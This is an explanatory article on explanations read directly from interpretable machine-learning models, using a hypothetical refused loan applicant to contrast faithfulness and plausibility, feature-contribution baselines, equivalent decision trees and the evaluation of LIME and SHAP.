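# Explanations read directly from interpretable models, and why people can find them implausible

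## Interpretable models and how an explanation is read from them

An interpretable model is a machine-learning model whose form lets people read how it reaches a prediction. Examples include a small decision tree and a short formula that adds up a few weighted numbers. Such models matter most when someone is owed a reason for a decision, such as a person whose loan application a bank refuses. People can read the reason directly from the model, without building a second tool to reconstruct it.

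An explanation copied directly from a model can be entirely true to the model and still be hard to follow or believe. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing and acceptable the explanation is to the person who receives it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that many authors conflated the two. In their example, an extra component writes a sentence of explanation beside each prediction, and engineers train it on explanations that people wrote. The component learns to produce sentences that sound right to people, but nothing in the training ties those sentences to what the model computed. A recent thesis on language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026),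 still draws the distinction in much the same terms.

### Features, training and prediction

A lender's records of old loans might list properties of each borrower, such as age or the number of missed payments, along with the outcome, which is whether the borrower defaulted (failed to repay). Each property that a model takes as input is called a feature. In training, a program searches among candidate models of a chosen form for one whose outputs closely match the recorded outcomes. The trained model is a fixed procedure that turns feature values into an output. Its output for a new case is called the prediction, which may be a number, a probability or a decision such as "refuse".

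A model's form is set before the search for a specific model begins, and it largely determines whether anyone can read the result. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* makes this point with ordinary linear regression, which can only return a linear formula because it searches only linear formulas. A neural network, by contrast, can take millions of multiplications across many layers to make one prediction, more than a person can follow.

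A hypothetical loan applicant has missed one payment, uses 60% of her available credit, and has spent five years in her job.

### One applicant, four models

The literature has a fairly settled list of interpretable model types. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) lists decision trees, rules and linear models. *Inherently Interpretable Models*, a lecture from LMU Munich, also includes generalized additive models, a more flexible extension of linear models.

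A decision tree is a branching series of tests. Each test compares one feature with a threshold, and each end point, or leaf, gives a prediction. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) describes a program that grows a tree by trying thresholds on every feature, keeping the split that sorts the training cases most accurately, and repeating this within each resulting group. The program stops when the added complexity outweighs any gain on cases held back from training.

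Suppose the lender's tree first tests whether a person has missed at least one payment. For people who have, the next test is whether their credit use is above 50%. For people who haven't, it is whether they have been in their job for less than a year. In both cases, a yes leads to refusal and a no to approval. The applicant has missed a payment and her credit use is 60%, so she is refused. The explanation consists of the test results along her path and the decision they lead to: at least one missed payment and credit use above 50%, so refuse.

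That list of tests, from the root of the tree (its first test) to the leaf, is a path explanation. It is unambiguous because, as *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) points out, exactly one path fits any input and the leaf at its end gives the prediction. The explanation omits her five years in the job because no test on her path involves them. It also doesn't rank its conditions. Both had to hold, and the tree contains no number for how much each one mattered. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) notes that paths in bigger trees can also include redundant conditions, meaning that the other conditions guarantee the prediction without them.

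A rule list is a column of if-then rules, tried in order until one applies. It is close kin to the tree: *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) notes that anyone can turn a tree into rules, though the reverse does not hold. A list for the same lender might run like this:

1. If there are three or more missed payments, refuse.
2. Else, if the applicant has ten or more years in the job, approve.
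3. Else, if credit use is above 50%, refuse.
4. Else, approve.

The applicant has one missed payment and five years in the job, so rules 1 and 2 do not apply. Rule 3 does, and she is refused. Credit use above 50% does not explain the refusal by itself, because someone with the same 60% credit use and twelve years in the job would get the loan under rule 2. Each "else" means that no earlier rule applied, which is why the 2018 survey of black-box explanation warns that nobody can read a rule in an ordered list apart from the rules before it. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) likewise argues that decision lists need some care before a set of conditions taken from them counts as a correct explanation. The complete explanation is that she has fewer than three missed payments, less than ten years in the job, and credit use above 50%. This is correct but a little strange, because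 it includes having few missed payments among the reasons for refusing her.

A linear model has no branches. It multiplies each feature by a number, the feature's weight, and adds the products to a constant, the intercept. Logistic regression is the version for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose the lender's training produced this formula:

log-odds of default = −1.0 + 0.8 × missed payments + 0.03 × credit use (%) − 0.04 × years in job

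For the applicant the sum is −1.0 + 0.8 + 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.4.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.80 means odds of 0.80 to 0.20, or four to one. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero when the probability is one half, positive when it is higher, and negative when it is lower. Log-odds of 1.4 mean odds of e^1.4, about 4.06 to 1, and a probability of 4.06 / 5.06, or about 0.80. If the lender refuses everyone whose predicted probability of default is above one half, which is the same as log-odds above zero, she is refused here too.

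The model uses log-odds because a weighted sum can be any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. *Logistic Regression*, from the same textbook as *Methods Overview*, explains that one more unit of a feature adds its weight to the log-odds and so multiplies the odds by e raised to that weight. For missed payments, the multiplier is e^0.8, about 2.2. But the weight of 0.8 doesn't correspond to a fixed change in percentage points, because the change depends on the starting probability. A second missed payment would raise this applicant's log-odds from 1.4 to 2.2 and her probability of default from 80% to 90%. For a much safer person, at log-odds of −3, one more missed payment would raise the probability from about 5% to about 10%.

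A generalized additive model keeps the sum but replaces the straight-line terms with curves. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write it as a constant plus f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) and so on, where each f is a function of one feature, learned from the training data. A person can therefore plot each curve separately and read its height at the applicant's value. If the constant is −0.3 and the curves are at 0.7 for one missed payment, 1.1 for 60% credit use and −0.1 for five years in the job, the total is 1.4, the same as before.

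The curve also shows how the total would change if the feature's value changed. Suppose the curve for credit use is flat at −0.5 up to 30%, climbs to 1.1 at 60%, and is flat again from there. Raising the applicant's credit use to 90% would then leave her total unchanged. Lowering it to 30% would take 1.6 off the total, leaving log-odds of −0.2 and a probability of about 0.45, and she would get the loan. The logistic model matches this one completely at her current values, but in it the same reduction takes off only 0.9 and leaves her at 0.62, so she would still be refused.

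All four models refuse her, but each yields a different explanation. Models with similar performance can have quite different interpretations, which *Methods Overview* calls the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which several accounts of one murder fit the events equally well. The explanations don't contradict each other as long as each is taken as a description of its own model. To conclude from a model that missed payments really make people default, one has to assume that the model's structure reflects the world's.

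### Quoting a model, or building a second one

All the explanations so far are model-inherent, meaning that they consist of the parts of the model that made the prediction, such as the tests on the path, the rules down to the one that applied, or the terms of the sum. A post-hoc explanation instead comes from a separate method applied to the model after training. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) similarly distinguishes models that produce their own explanations from methods that produce explanations for a separately trained model.

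LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is an example of a post-hoc method. Suppose the lender used a neural network. LIME would generate made-up applicants similar to the real one, run the network on each, and fit a simple model, such as a linear formula, to the network's outputs, giving the most similar applicants the most influence. The weights of that formula are the explanation. Staniak and Biecek (2018), in *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages*, built a variant that generates similar cases by changing the original one feature at a time. They tried it on a model that rates Portuguese wines from 11 chemical properties. The model gave one wine a score of 5.03, and their software explained the score by fitting an ordinary linear regression to the model's behaviour around that wine.

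The fitted regression is a second model, and it did not produce the 5.03. Its answers resemble the first model's in a small neighbourhood, but it may work differently. Quoting a tree path involves no second model. The LMU lecture lists this as an advantage of interpretable models, since leaving out the extra method removes a source of error. Jacovi and Goldberg are more cautious and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs checking.

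People accept the extra source of error because the opaque models often predict better. The same lecture compares four models on bike-rental data by the share of the variation in rentals each accounts for. A linear model reached 0.83 and a single tree 0.74. A random forest, which pools the outputs of many trees, reached 0.88, and a tuned boosting model, which also combines many small models, reached 0.89. The two opaque models did better, though the linear model was not far behind.

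Researchers still treat inherently interpretable models and post-hoc methods as rival approaches. In the subtitle of *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026) call the inherent approach "a contrasting paradigm". But the distinction is not always clear. In an example from *Methods Overview*, a person explains a linear prediction by multiplying each weight by the feature's value and then subtracting the average of that product over the data. This looks like reading the explanation directly from the model, but the results are Shapley values, which most people class as post-hoc. Shapley values come from game theory, where they are a way of dividing a joint result among its contributors. Subtracting the average can change which feature ranks first.

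### Which feature mattered most?

A refused applicant will probably want to know the main reason. A tree path lists the conditions that led to the refusal but doesn't rank them by importance. The numbers in the logistic formula can be used to rank the reasons, but there are several ways to do so.

One way to read an explanation from the model is to rank the features by the size of their weights. Missed payments have by far the largest weight, at 0.8, compared with 0.04 for years in the job and 0.03 for credit use.

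Another way is to multiply each weight by the applicant's value for that feature, which gives the feature's contribution to her total. Credit use now makes the largest contribution, at 1.8, while missed payments contribute 0.8 and years in the job −0.2.

The remaining way is to compare her with someone else, such as the average applicant, who might have 0.5 missed payments, 50% credit use and 8 years in the job. Multiplying each weight by her difference from the average gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for missed payments, 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 for credit use, and −0.04 × −3 = 0.12 for years in the job, so missed payments again contribute the most.

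| Feature | Her value | Weight | Weight × value | Weight × (value − average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Credit use (%) | 60 | 0.03 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Years in job | 5 | −0.04 | −0.2 | 0.12 |

The last two columns both show a feature's contribution, which is its weight multiplied either by its value or by the difference between its value and a stated baseline. The contribution of years in the job changes sign between the columns, because her five years count in her favour when measured from zero but against her when measured from the average of eight.

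These rankings are all arithmetically correct, but they differ because they answer different questions. The weight is how far the log-odds would move for any applicant if the feature increased by one unit. Weight times value is how far the feature moved this applicant's log-odds from where a value of zero would have left them. The comparison with the average shows why her prediction is higher than the typical one. Reading an explanation off the formula therefore requires choosing a question and, for the weights, choosing units as well.

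The size of a weight depends on the units of its feature. If the lender recorded credit use as a fraction, 0.6 instead of 60%, training would produce a weight of 3.0 instead of 0.03. The predictions would not change, but credit use would move from last to first in the ranking by weight. Rousseeuw (2024), in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, gives a real example, a formula that predicts a car's horsepower. Its weights are 2.466 for top speed in miles per hour, −13.13 for length in metres, and 0.063 for engine displacement in cubic centimetres. Rousseeuw also measured how much each term of the formula varies from car to car. The standard deviation is about 6 horsepower for the length term, 68 for top speed, and 92 for displacement, the reverse of their order by size of weight.

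Weight times value doesn't depend on the unit, since the weight shrinks by whatever factor the value grows, but it does depend on where the scale starts. Suppose the lender counts payments made on time over the past twelve months instead of payments missed. The applicant now has 11, the weight becomes −0.8, and the intercept rises from −1.0 to 8.6. Her log-odds are still 1.4. But weight times value for her payment record is now −8.8, by far the biggest item in the sum, and it counts in her favour. The comparison with the average is still 0.4, since the average applicant has 11.5 on-time payments and −0.8 × (11 − 11.5) = 0.4. Staniak and Biecek chose the version with the average subtracted because changing the unit or origin doesn't affect it.

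Multiplying each weight by its feature's value also involves a hidden baseline, because it compares the applicant with a person whose every feature is zero. In the lender's formula, that person has no missed payments, no credit use and no time in the job, which is imaginable, but the zero case is often absurd. The *Logistic Regression* chapter has a model that predicts whether a penguin is female from its body measurements. Its intercept, 95.86, gives odds of about 4 × 10^41 to 1 that a penguin whose bill and flippers have a length of zero is female. The contribution of a categorical feature also depends on how it is coded. If a lender codes men as 0 and women as 1, sex contributes nothing for men, and swapping the codes makes it contribute nothing for women. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), using the mean as the baseline gives the same contribution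 whichever way gender is encoded, and the mean is arguably a reasonable choice for linear models.

Once the baseline is fixed, a linear formula has only one possible set of contributions, given three requirements that Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) examine in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. The contributions must add up to the difference between the prediction for the case and the prediction for the baseline. A feature that never affects the output must get zero. And when a model is a weighted sum of smaller models, its contributions must be the same weighted sum of theirs. In the lender's formula, for example, the piece 0.03 × credit use involves no other feature, so the others get zero from it and credit use gets the entire difference, 0.03 × (60 − baseline). Doing the same for the other pieces and adding the results gives each feature a contribution of weight × (value − baseline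 value). Taimeskhanov and Garreau think these requirements are too restrictive for models in general, but they are useful for linear ones because they show that any dispute over the contributions must be about the baseline.

They also presuppose that the aim is to explain the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared contributions measured from the mean with a rival calculation that lets correlated features share credit. In one test they fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to US health-survey data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. The rival calculation still gave body mass index some credit, because it is correlated with features that are in the model. This is wrong as an account of how the model reached its output. It may be what a biologist looking for causes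 wants, though, and in a simulated search for the genes behind a drug response, the rival calculation recovered more of the true ones.

Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by contribution, then set up to ten of them to the average, one after another, and tracked the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell much faster when they ranked features by weight × (value − mean) than when they used the rival ranking. This is expected, because setting a feature to its mean in a linear model removes exactly that contribution. The contribution is therefore useful for showing how much the log-odds would change if the applicant were average in that one feature.

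Reading a formula this way can explain a case in fairly human terms. Rousseeuw fitted a logistic regression to 1,000 German loan applications. The first came from a woman in her sixties who wanted a small, short loan to buy a television. Everything about her application except a high interest rate contributed above the average, and the model put her chance of success at over 90%. It gave the next applicant, a young man who wanted a larger and longer loan, a 48% chance. Rousseeuw also used the explanation to show how the young man could raise the prediction to 89%, by naming a used car as the purpose, choosing fewer months, and having his mother apply in his place.

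The average applicant is only one possible point of comparison, and American lending rules recognise another. *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the notices that lenders must send, describes how a lender that uses a credit score may pick the reasons for a refusal. The lender may pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

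The two comparisons give different main reasons for the invented applicant's refusal. The average applicant in the example has log-odds of 0.58, so the lender would refuse that person too. Suppose people who only just pass have on average 0.5 missed payments, 30% credit use and 7.5 years in the job, which gives them log-odds of exactly zero. Compared with them, the applicant's missed payments contribute 0.4 as before, her years in the job 0.1, and her credit use 0.03 × 30 = 0.9. Credit use is now the main reason, and this is probably the more useful answer for someone who wants to know why she didn't get the loan. Rousseeuw cites a review by Verdinelli and Wasserman which found that no neutral measure of a feature's contribution can exist. Two lenders could apply the same formula to the same woman, list different reasons first in their letters, and both report the model correctly.

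## Faithfulness: does quoting the model guarantee a true explanation?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for reading explanations from the model itself. Her 2018 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use interpretable models for decisions like those in courts and hospitals, because the explanations such models provide are "faithful to what the model actually computes". The argument is that a small tree or formula contains the model's whole calculation, so an explanation that copies the parts responsible for a prediction can't misdescribe them.

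Rudin also argues that any post-hoc explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If a separate explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be an equivalent, readable model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%.

Rudin also argues that matching a model's predictions isn't enough to make an explanation faithful. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a second model could use race to reproduce many of the predictions even if COMPAS never used it. Explaining a prediction by the person's race would then fit the output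 but misdescribe how COMPAS calculated it.

### Is the whole calculation there to read?

Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about "inherently interpretable" models applies first to the assumption that we can read the whole calculation. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that designers often make only part of a model readable. For example, one kind of neural network answers questions by running a series of smaller networks with names like "find" and "filter". We can see the order in which they run, but each one is opaque and may not do what its name suggests. Many researchers once read attention weights as the importance of each word, but that interpretation failed for a similar reason.

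Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the whole of a decision tree is readable. But the tree doesn't explain how its inputs were produced. If one of the lender's features is a credit score bought from another company, the path "score below 600, so refuse" copies the tree exactly, but the reader still knows nothing about how the company calculated the score.

An explanation copied from the model also leaves things out. A path, for example, omits the branches the applicant didn't take. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, remark that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", because an explanation is an approximation that loses information and will diverge from the model's reasoning for some inputs.

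They were writing about neural networks that process language, and their point applies less strongly to a decision tree. A path explanation lists every test the program ran on an applicant, with the results, rather than approximating the calculation. It is harder to settle whether faithfulness means an accurate record of those steps, but if it does, a path is as faithful as an explanation can be.

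### What counts as a model's reasoning?

Jacovi and Goldberg say a faithful explanation must accurately describe the model's "reasoning process". They found no agreement on what such a process is or how to compare two of them, so they examined the tests researchers were already using and identified three assumptions behind them.

The "model assumption" is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. An explanation that is itself a model is also unfaithful if its predictions differ from those of the model it explains.

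The "prediction assumption" makes the same link within one model: its decisions about two similar cases are alike exactly when it reasons about them similarly. A method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. This test is so demanding that quoting the lender's rule list from the previous section word for word fails it. An applicant with no missed payments, 40% credit use, and nine years and eleven months in the job matches none of the first three rules, so the last one approves the loan. A month later, the rule for people with ten or more years in the job approves it instead. The two explanations look quite different, although the applicant has hardly changed and the decision is the same.

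The "linearity assumption" is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Researchers rely on it when they delete the inputs an explanation marks as important and check whether the prediction changes. The logistic formula satisfies it exactly on the log-odds scale. A tree often doesn't, because one failed test may be enough for a refusal whatever the other features are. Jacovi and Goldberg don't necessarily endorse this assumption, and they leave the merits of all three assumptions for later discussion.

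They also recommend that researchers say whether they are evaluating faithfulness or plausibility, and that they put inherently interpretable models through the same tests as post-hoc methods. They advise against asking people to judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. This argument is less convincing for a small decision tree, where a person can compare the explanation with the tree. They also advise against grading explanations against answers that people wrote, because a faithful explanation of a mistaken prediction has to report the mistaken reasoning.

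An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would trust the more sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

### Two trees that always agree

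Suppose the lender refuses anyone with three or more missed payments or credit use above 90%. A tree can test missed payments first and credit use only if the applicant passes, or it can run the tests in the opposite order.

| Applicant's problem | Decision | Path if missed payments come first | Path if credit use comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Approve | Under three missed; credit use 90% or less | Credit use 90% or less; under three missed |
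| Missed payments only | Refuse | Three or more missed | Credit use 90% or less; three or more missed |
| Credit use only | Refuse | Under three missed; credit use above 90% | Credit use above 90% |
| Both | Refuse | Three or more missed | Credit use above 90% |

The two trees make the same decision about every applicant. But for an applicant with four missed payments and 95% credit use, one tree's path includes only the missed payments and the other's only the credit use. Path reading is unfaithful under the model assumption because it gives different explanations for two models with identical predictions. If faithfulness concerns the steps a model takes, both paths are faithful, since each lists exactly the test its tree ran.

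Such pairs are common. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) used records of 6,907 people released from prison to collect all the small trees that came close to the best score at predicting rearrest. On average, they found 12,785 trees but only 2,135 different sets of predictions. Training programs usually return one tree from such a group arbitrarily. The researchers, who include Rudin, concede that decision trees "can be misleading", because each tree fixes both the classifier and a particular way of evaluating it.

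Gini importance, another common way of reading a tree, makes the problem worse. It scores each feature by how well its tests sort the training cases by outcome. McTavish and colleagues tried it on a pair of trees with two features, each true half the time, where the outcome required both. In each tree, the feature tested second scored twice as high as the one tested first. The arithmetic is the same for an "or" rule. So on similar data, the tree that tests missed payments first would rank credit use as most important, even though the applicant's path through it shows missed payments.

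The applicant's situation illustrates the case for judging faithfulness by the model's predictions. Suppose her letter mentions only missed payments, and she proves they were a bank error. She would expect to get the loan, but the lender would refuse her again because of her credit use. She would have known this in advance if the explanation had depended only on the lender's policy, and not on the order of the tests.

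A sufficient reason is a smallest set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. In both trees, this applicant has the same two sufficient reasons, her missed payments alone and her credit use alone. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) proved in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* that any two classifiers make the same predictions if and only if they have the same sets of sufficient reasons. Sufficient reasons therefore meet the model assumption, unlike path explanations.

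But the guarantee covers only the complete set of sufficient reasons, which can be enormous. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev built a tree with 1,203 nodes (tests and leaves) that has at least 2^200 sufficient reasons for one of its decisions. Finding a single reason is quick. Their program starts with a set of conditions that guarantees the decision and tries to drop them one at a time, keeping a condition only if the rest wouldn't guarantee the decision without it. For this applicant, the program is left with credit use if it tries to drop missed payments first, and with missed payments if it tries to drop credit use first. Because the result can depend on the order, reporting only one sufficient reason brings back the arbitrariness that the complete set removes.

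The order of the tests can also matter in itself, but a description of the predictions alone would leave it out. If the lender has no record of the applicant's payments, the tree that tests them first cannot continue, while the other can refuse her on credit use alone. McTavish and colleagues add that features often cost money to obtain, so the order affects what the tree's user pays. An engineer looking for a fault also needs to know which test ran.

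Judging by predictions also creates a problem for Rudin's argument. LIME and SHAP, a widely used tool that estimates Shapley values, both work from a model's inputs and outputs. McTavish and colleagues note that such methods don't distinguish between trees with identical predictions. The post-hoc methods therefore pass this test, while quoting the model fails it. Rudin's COMPAS objection depends on the opposite standard, under which an explanation that fits the outputs can still misdescribe the computation.

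More than one explanation can be correct, even among those that depend only on the predictions. The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes this point about Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets, which are much the same as sufficient reasons. The applicant can be compared with someone who has neither problem, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. Adding either problem to the clean record moves the output from 0 to 1, and adding the other afterwards changes nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each problem a Shapley value of one half. "Each contributed half" and "either was enough" are both correct, but she can learn only from the second that fixing one problem won't help.

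Linear formulas have a milder version of the same problem. Counting on-time payments instead of missed ones changes the feature's weight times its value, but not the predictions or the comparison with the average applicant. Anyone who accepts the model assumption therefore has a reason to prefer that comparison.

The model assumption seems too strong as a definition of reasoning in trees, because the two trees visibly do different things. It is still a good test of whether an explanation shows what the decision depends on, which is usually what a refused applicant wants to know. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves suggest treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. The second approach suits the two trees. For refused applicants with only one problem, both paths give the same reason once the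 redundant condition is dropped, so the trees disagree only about people with both problems. If those people make up 3% of the refusals, the order of the tests affects the reason given in 3% of the letters.

### True explanations that people misread

An accurate explanation can also leave its reader with a false belief. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses systems in which one neural network selects words from a text and another makes the prediction from those words alone. Researchers had called the selected words a faithful explanation because the predicting network receives nothing else. But a reader will naturally assume that the system picked out the important words and then weighed them, which may be false.

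The quoted words may not fully explain the prediction. In one example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. Suppose the selecting network has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews. It could in effect classify the review as negative because of that word, then pass only "disappointed" to the other network, which would also predict a negative review. The explanation that the prediction came from "disappointed" alone would be correct, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would still change the prediction.

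Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether the positions of the selected words could reveal the original system's decision. They trained a new classifier to guess the decision from those positions alone, without seeing any of the words. For one system, it guessed correctly on 69% of IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50%. They note that the design allows the predicting network to use this pattern, but the result doesn't prove that it did.

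They conclude that an explanation should be "human-aligned" as well as faithful. It is faithful if it accurately describes what caused the decision, and human-aligned if the model behaves the way people assume it does when they see the explanation.

A tree has no hidden channel of this sort, but people can still misread its paths. Someone who reads "three or more missed payments, so refuse" may infer that the lender looked at her credit use and found it acceptable, or that she would have got the loan with a clean payment record. Neither follows, because the program stopped at the first failed test without checking her credit use. Saying so in the letter could prevent the mistake.

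Contributions can be misread in a similar way. The woman in the previous section had spent five years in her job, which raised her predicted risk relative to the average applicant's because the average applicant had served longer. Each extra year lowers her predicted risk, but she might conclude from the contribution that the model penalises long service.

### Interpretable models as answer keys

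Researchers also use interpretable models to test post-hoc explanation methods. They train a model whose reasons they can read, run the method on it as if the model were opaque, and compare the method's explanation with those reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with decision trees and logistic regressions that classified book and DVD reviews as positive or negative. They restricted the models so that no prediction used more than 10 words, and treated those words as the correct answer. LIME, which could also name 10 words, recovered over 90% of them on average for both kinds of model. The score didn't measure whether LIME ranked the words correctly by importance or correctly identified whether each word pushed the prediction toward positive or negative.

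Later results have been less favourable to LIME:

- Lahiri and Edakunni (2020), in *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*, used the features on the paths of shallow trees as the answer. LIME's recall was 0.72, 0.81 and 0.98 on three datasets.
- *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021) reports a comparison on a logistic regression for clinical notes. SHAP's top words matched the model's own almost exactly, while LIME's list shared only two, "intubated" and "unrespons".
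- Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models that add up separate terms, so that the true contributions were known. They measured error on a scale where 0 means that the contributions are in the right proportions and 1 means no resemblance. For generalized additive models on three real datasets, LIME's error was between 0.71 and 0.95, and SHAP's was at most 0.003.

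Carmichael and Scheirer still answer their title question with "a nuanced 'no'", because every method they tested, including SHAP, got worse as the models included more interactions between features. SHAP's near-perfect scores are also less impressive than they look. For a model that is a sum of one-feature terms, a Shapley value measured from the average is the term minus its average, which is the same quantity SHAP was scored against.

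Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang, in *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, got a much worse result for SHAP on the same type of model. Across nine datasets, the correlation between SHAP's ranking of features and the ranking read from the model ran from −0.01 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two studies used mostly different datasets, but part of the gap probably comes from how they scored the tools. Carmichael and Scheirer first converted each tool's output to the definition of contribution used in the reference answers, whereas Sun and colleagues ranked features using the tools' default outputs.

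They also tested small neural networks that software can split exactly into linear pieces. In a network with 634 pieces, LIME and SHAP each put fewer than one of their top five features in the correct position on average. That network had badly overfitted its training data, though, so a lender would have little reason to use it.

Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, thinks the most reasonable test available for an explanation method is to compare its output with explanations read directly from interpretable models. If researchers instead delete the features that an explanation marks as important and the prediction doesn't change, the explanation may be wrong, or the model may be behaving oddly on damaged input. When the correct explanation comes from the model itself, a mismatch is the explanation method's error. The main limitation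 is that people want these methods for opaque models, and success on a simple model may not carry over. Failure is more informative because, as Carmichael and Scheirer argue, a method that can't explain a simple additive model shouldn't be expected to do well on a typical neural network, which has more interactions between features.

Researchers also have to choose which of the model's numbers to use as the key. Some have used a logistic regression's weights, which are the same for every case. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) instead multiplies each weight by the feature's value, which gives the terms that add up to the log-odds. For the applicant in the previous section, missed payments rank first by weight, but credit use ranks first by weight times value. A tool that correctly compared her with the average applicant would put missed payments first, so its main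 reason would be marked wrong if the key were weight times value.

Using a tree's path as the answer key assumes that the path is the correct explanation, and the two trees give reason to doubt that. Suppose a post-hoc method gives credit use as the reason for refusing the applicant with four missed payments and 95% credit use. The method scores zero against the tree that tests missed payments first and full marks against the tree that tests credit use first, even though both trees make the same decision for every applicant.

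## Plausibility and the properties it is confused with

A rejected loan applicant may accept that a letter describes the lender's decision tree correctly and still find the reason absurd. Researchers would call that explanation implausible. But they define plausibility in several ways, and the same explanation can be plausible under one definition and implausible under another.

Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, quote a later definition by Jacovi and Goldberg, which requires the explanation to be convincing about the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. Rizzo and colleagues themselves define plausibility as how well an explanation fits the user's understanding of the model's inner workings.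 Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, call one model more plausible than another if a user is more likely to accept it, meaning to agree that it is satisfactory or right.

Suppose a bug makes a lender's model favour applications that arrive on odd-numbered days. The engineer who found the bug reads the explanation "approved because the application arrived on the 17th". The explanation is highly plausible by Rizzo and colleagues' definition, because it fits what she knows about the model, but implausible by Jacovi and Goldberg's later one, because it does nothing to convince her that the loan is a good idea. Whether she accepts it in Fürnkranz and colleagues' sense depends on the alternative explanations and on whether she wants to know about the model or the borrower.

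An explanation can convince someone that the model reached its prediction in a certain way, or that the prediction is right. Many researchers use "plausibility" to mean something close to the second. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes plausibility as agreement with human expectations, for example that the model focuses on what a person would. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) calls an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning. Both definitions compare the explanation with how a person would have decided.

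### Hard to follow, or hard to believe

People call explanations implausible for two different reasons. One is that they can't follow the explanation. Rizzo and colleagues have no doubt that the weights of a linear formula are faithful once the features are on a common scale, but they say the formula's plausibility to a non-expert "is not guaranteed". An applicant who doesn't know what a logarithm is can't really disbelieve the lender's log-odds formula, because she doesn't know what it means.

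At other times people understand an explanation perfectly and don't believe it. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling temperatures on even-numbered ones. This rule is easy to apply correctly, but hardly anyone would believe it. Although shortening an explanation may help people who can't follow it, this rule is already about as short as possible.

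Fürnkranz and colleagues call the two properties comprehensibility and justifiability. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. Simulatability, which is whether a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, is closely related. A model is more justifiable than another if it violates fewer of the constraints that the user's prior knowledge imposes, as when a lender might insist that an extra missed payment must never lower the predicted risk. The weather rule is very comprehensible but not at all justifiable.

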